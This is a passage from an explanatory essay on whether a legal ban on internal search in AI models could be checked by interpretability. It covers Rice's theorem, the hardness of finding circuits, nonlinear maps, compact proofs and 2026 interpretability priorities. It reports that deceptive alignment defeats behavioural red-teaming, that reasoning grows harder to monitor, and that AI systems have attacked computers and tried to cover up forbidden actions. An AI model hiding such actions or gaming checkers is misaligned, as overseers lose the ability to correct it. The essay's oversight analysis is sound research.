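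In ordinary software, running time might reveal which method a program uses. But a transformer of a given design does about the same amount of calculation for every prompt of the same length, whichever method its weights contain.

The size of a table is a better clue. With 100,000 possible tokens, a table covering every 100-token prompt would need 10⁵⁰⁰ entries, so no language model can contain one. But a model could store answers to common questions, use rules of thumb for most others and search only in rare cases, which a test might never include.

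Behavioural tests are more useful for the world-state rule, since an overseer can disconnect a lever and see whether the model still adapts. But Barez and colleagues stress in their November 2026 review that standard behavioural safety measures, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), are not robust against deceptive alignment.

### What Rice's theorem covers

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This seems to rule out inspection as a way to check programs for such properties.

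Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print the word "attack". Someone could give it a program that silently runs a calculation and then prints "attack". The checker's answer would show whether the calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every calculation, so no such checker can exist.

The theorem applies to what programs compute, not how they compute it. The two programs that find the largest number behave identically, so the theorem does not determine whether a checker could tell them apart. Some questions about how a program works are also undecidable for arbitrary programs, such as whether a program will ever reach a particular line of its code. Others are easy to answer, such as whether the code has more than 100 lines.

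A trained network is also much more limited than an arbitrary program. Its weights are fixed, its numbers have limited precision and its prompts have a maximum length, so every forward pass ends. In principle, an overseer could run every possible prompt and record every activation. In practice, this is feasible for the 16.8 million inputs in the four-number task but not for the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

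An agent that can write unlimited notes and read them back is closer to an arbitrary program than its network alone is. So Rice's theorem is more relevant to whether the fundraising agent will ever send a fraudulent letter than to whether its network contains a search.

### The cost of finding a circuit

An inspector can look for a circuit, a part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour, instead of running every prompt. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how hard this is in multi-layer perceptrons, the blocks of ordinary neurons that transformers also contain.

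One problem Adolfi and colleagues studied is finding a circuit, no larger than a given size, that produces the same output as the whole network for one input. A network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible sets of neurons, far too many to try. They proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. They also ruled out five kinds of efficient approximation to the smallest circuit.

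The problem is probably harder still if the circuit has to match the network on all inputs. For a single known input, an inspector can convert the problem into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that good software exists for. There is probably no efficient way to do this conversion for the all-inputs version. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look right on test data can fail on other inputs.

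Some less ambitious questions take little computation to answer. An inspector can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the last removal still works, and it needs the last neuron removed. For 300 neurons, this takes at most 300 removals, though the circuit may still contain many neurons that contribute nothing. An inspector can also choose 20 neurons and check whether the output stays the same when any combination of them is removed, which takes about a million tests.

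These hardness results describe the worst case, and trained networks could be easier to analyse, although Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The results also concern circuits for a specified behaviour, whereas checking the broad ban means determining whether any part of a network performs a search. Nobody has defined "search" precisely enough to prove a comparable theorem. The results therefore show that even a better-defined task can be intractable, but they don't show that the ban is impossible to check.

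Researchers use shortcuts to reduce the cost. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component it tests. In their overview *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) describe a cheaper method, attribution patching, which estimates the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how sensitive a score is to each activation. For each component,

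estimated effect = sensitivity of the score × change in the activation

If the score rises by 3 for every unit of activation, and the patch would lower the activation by 0.5, the estimated effect is −1.5. The estimate relies on the score changing at a constant rate, so it can be wrong when the patch changes the activation by a large amount.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another method, CircuitLasso, and compares the computation it needs with that of a leading method based on interventions. The computation CircuitLasso needs grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the network, so doubling that number requires about four times as much.

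### Which descriptions of a network count

Even when inspectors can carry out the analysis, they may match the same network to different algorithms. A common test is to change part of the network and check whether the effect is what they would expect if it ran a proposed algorithm. For example, the sentence "Ann and Bob found a coin, and Bob gave it to" should end with "Ann". A simple algorithm first records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. If the network works this way, some part of its activations should hold that record. Copying that part from a run in which Ann is the giver into the original run should change the answer from "Ann" to "Bob".

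Because the record may be spread over many neurons, researchers apply a mathematical map that gathers it in one place, make the swap, and reverse the map. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, since they assume that networks store information linearly.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without that restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer's activations differ for every input, and that some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output. Roughly, the proof works because a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would do, and choose new activations that produce the algorithm's answer, so the map itself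 can perform the computation that the inspector attributes to the network.

Their experiments went further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can solve the task. Using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, they tested an algorithm for sentences like the one about Ann and Bob. With a complex map, even untrained models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, although they could not complete the sentences. The researchers measured this match on examples they had not used to train the maps, so testing on new examples did not expose the problem.

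In a dispute over the French word list, a regulator's expert could therefore match the model to an algorithm that compares candidate rules, while the developer's expert could match it to one that recognises a translation exercise. If the law allowed any map, both matches could be perfect, so it would have to specify which maps are allowed.

Allowing only linear maps would prevent this abuse, but there is good evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. A model could pass inspection because linear maps could not reveal its search. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

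The experiments suggest a partial safeguard. Simpler maps became sufficient as the largest Pythia model was trained, and linear maps came close to a perfect match only once training was complete. An overseer could therefore require a simple map to work much better on the trained model than on an untrained copy. This would rule out the most misleading matches, though the threshold for "simple" would still be somewhat arbitrary.

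Similar disagreements arise when researchers look for circuits. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that different methods of analysis can yield several circuits for the same behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapping the features of the same model got different results. A legal standard would therefore need to specify the method of analysis as well as the property to look for.

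### The cost of a guarantee

An inspector who explains 90% of a network without finding a search still has to rule one out in the other 10%, including on inputs nobody has tried. The most direct way to do this is with a proof about the whole network.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much computation such a proof takes for the four-number task. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and about 8,300 weights, to return the largest of four numbers. The transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy.

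These networks had learned a different method from the two described earlier. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies the numbers it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4, so 12 gets more than 11 times as much weight as 10. The largest number therefore usually dominates the output.

The researchers then used this explanation to shorten proofs of the networks' accuracy. The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and doesn't need the explanation. A shorter proof separates the network into parts and checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, because a network of this kind that succeeds on those must also succeed on the rest. Still shorter proofs replace some of the exact calculations with approximations.

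| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat groups of smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate more of the network's calculations | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the brute-force proof. Adding a fifth number would widen the gap, making the brute-force proof about 80 times as long but the second proof only about 1.6 times as long. This is encouraging because it shows that understanding a mechanism can greatly reduce the computation needed for a guarantee.

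But even the 95.3% guarantee leaves almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences uncovered, and the network might give any answer on those. That is a large gap for a rule meant to prevent rare catastrophes.

The guarantees weaken because a proof must cover the worst case for anything left unexplained. Suppose ten parts of a network each add an error of up to 1 to a score. If the errors are unrelated, most of them may cancel and leave a total of about 3, but without an explanation of why they cancel, the proof must allow for 10. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that for many networks, there is no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

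Kimi K3 has more than 300 million times as many weights as one of these networks, and nobody can write down the correct answer to every prompt it might receive. The proofs also guarantee only accuracy. To prove that a network contains no search, researchers would first need a formal definition of search.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method mainly as a way to grade explanations. A program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, then calculates the worst performance consistent with both. A more accurate explanation gives a higher guarantee, and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. This could help an overseer compare two experts' accounts of a small network, even if neither proves the network safe. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues guarantees for individual circuits.

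Most current tools are further from proving absence. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* notes that some methods of finding circuits can find only algorithms that the researcher has specified in advance. A tool that looks for gradient descent could miss a tree search. Cirillo and colleagues point out that feature dictionaries, which break activations into recognisable parts, are also not guaranteed to contain the concept an inspector is looking for. If an overseer finds no feature for "candidate plan", the model may not plan, or the dictionary may not have learned that concept.

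### Interpretability at the end of 2026

The leading companies now focus less on explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems by December 2025.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Its main aim used to be a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks, but it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Full understanding has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such translations in monitors for its working systems, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

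One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also cites incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, and its activations may contain evidence missing from its text.

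This work suits an investigation better than a ban. After an incident, investigators know which action they need to explain and which prompt led to it, so they can concentrate on one run of the model. An overseer enforcing the broad ban doesn't know in advance which actions or prompts to examine.

In their November review of interpretability research, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They warn of a widening gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. They also list false confidence from partial or mistaken explanations as a risk of interpretability itself. An inspection certificate could spread that confidence to people who have never seen the evidence.

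Inspectors would also like to apply what they learn from one model to the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), describes the universality hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. If it is false, they argue, identifying circuits could become unmanageable, because each network might do the same task differently. The 151 four-number networks all worked in much the same way, but they shared an architecture and a very simple task.

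### Grounds for optimism

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that neural networks are much easier to understand than most of his colleagues had thought. One well-known neuron in an image classifier seemed to show their disorder because it responded both to animal faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata concluded that it detects pointed shapes. He also found a neuron in a language model that responded to "pr", some scrambled web addresses and some Bengali text. The addresses contained "pr" words when decoded, and so did the Bengali when translated.

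Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With modern AI tools, he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes his preliminary estimates that, in the newer Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the units he counted have one main function and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He found similar results in Kimi K3.

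The same post warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Still, the results make it more plausible that AI tools could label most of a large model's neurons, which inspectors could never do by hand.

Labeling a model's parts would not be enough to show whether it complies with the broad ban. Hindustan Times reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that a complete picture will be hard to guarantee, because a neuron with an innocent meaning could combine with others to form a dangerous plan. A search could likewise consist entirely of parts with clear meanings, like the direction channels in the Sokoban network. Even if only 2% of GPT-2 XL's neurons remained unexplained, that would be about 6,000.

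It is also uncertain whether larger models are easier to read. Cammarata argues that they are, because their neurons have narrower meanings and each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons could be doing. Cirillo and colleagues describe contrary evidence from an experiment in which participants had to pick which of two images strongly activated a given neuron. Participants did better with the original network than with a scaled-up one. But the experiment tested people looking at images, so it is weak evidence about how well AI tools could read a language model.

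Partial explanations of a model are useful even if complete ones remain unavailable. An overseer who finds competing plans in a model has good evidence of a search, whatever the other neurons do. The overseer can also use a partial explanation to decide where to try activation patching.

Developers could also make models easier to inspect from the start. Barez and colleagues survey several ways to do this, including weight-sparse training, which keeps most of a network's weights at zero. An inspector has far fewer possible causes to consider for a neuron with ten connections than for one with ten thousand. The model would still have to perform well enough for developers to use it, which is one of Hubinger's six conditions for an acceptability predicate. Training a model to pass a checker's test can make the checker less reliable. Sparse training avoids some of this problem because it limits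 the network's connections without rewarding the network for passing a particular test.
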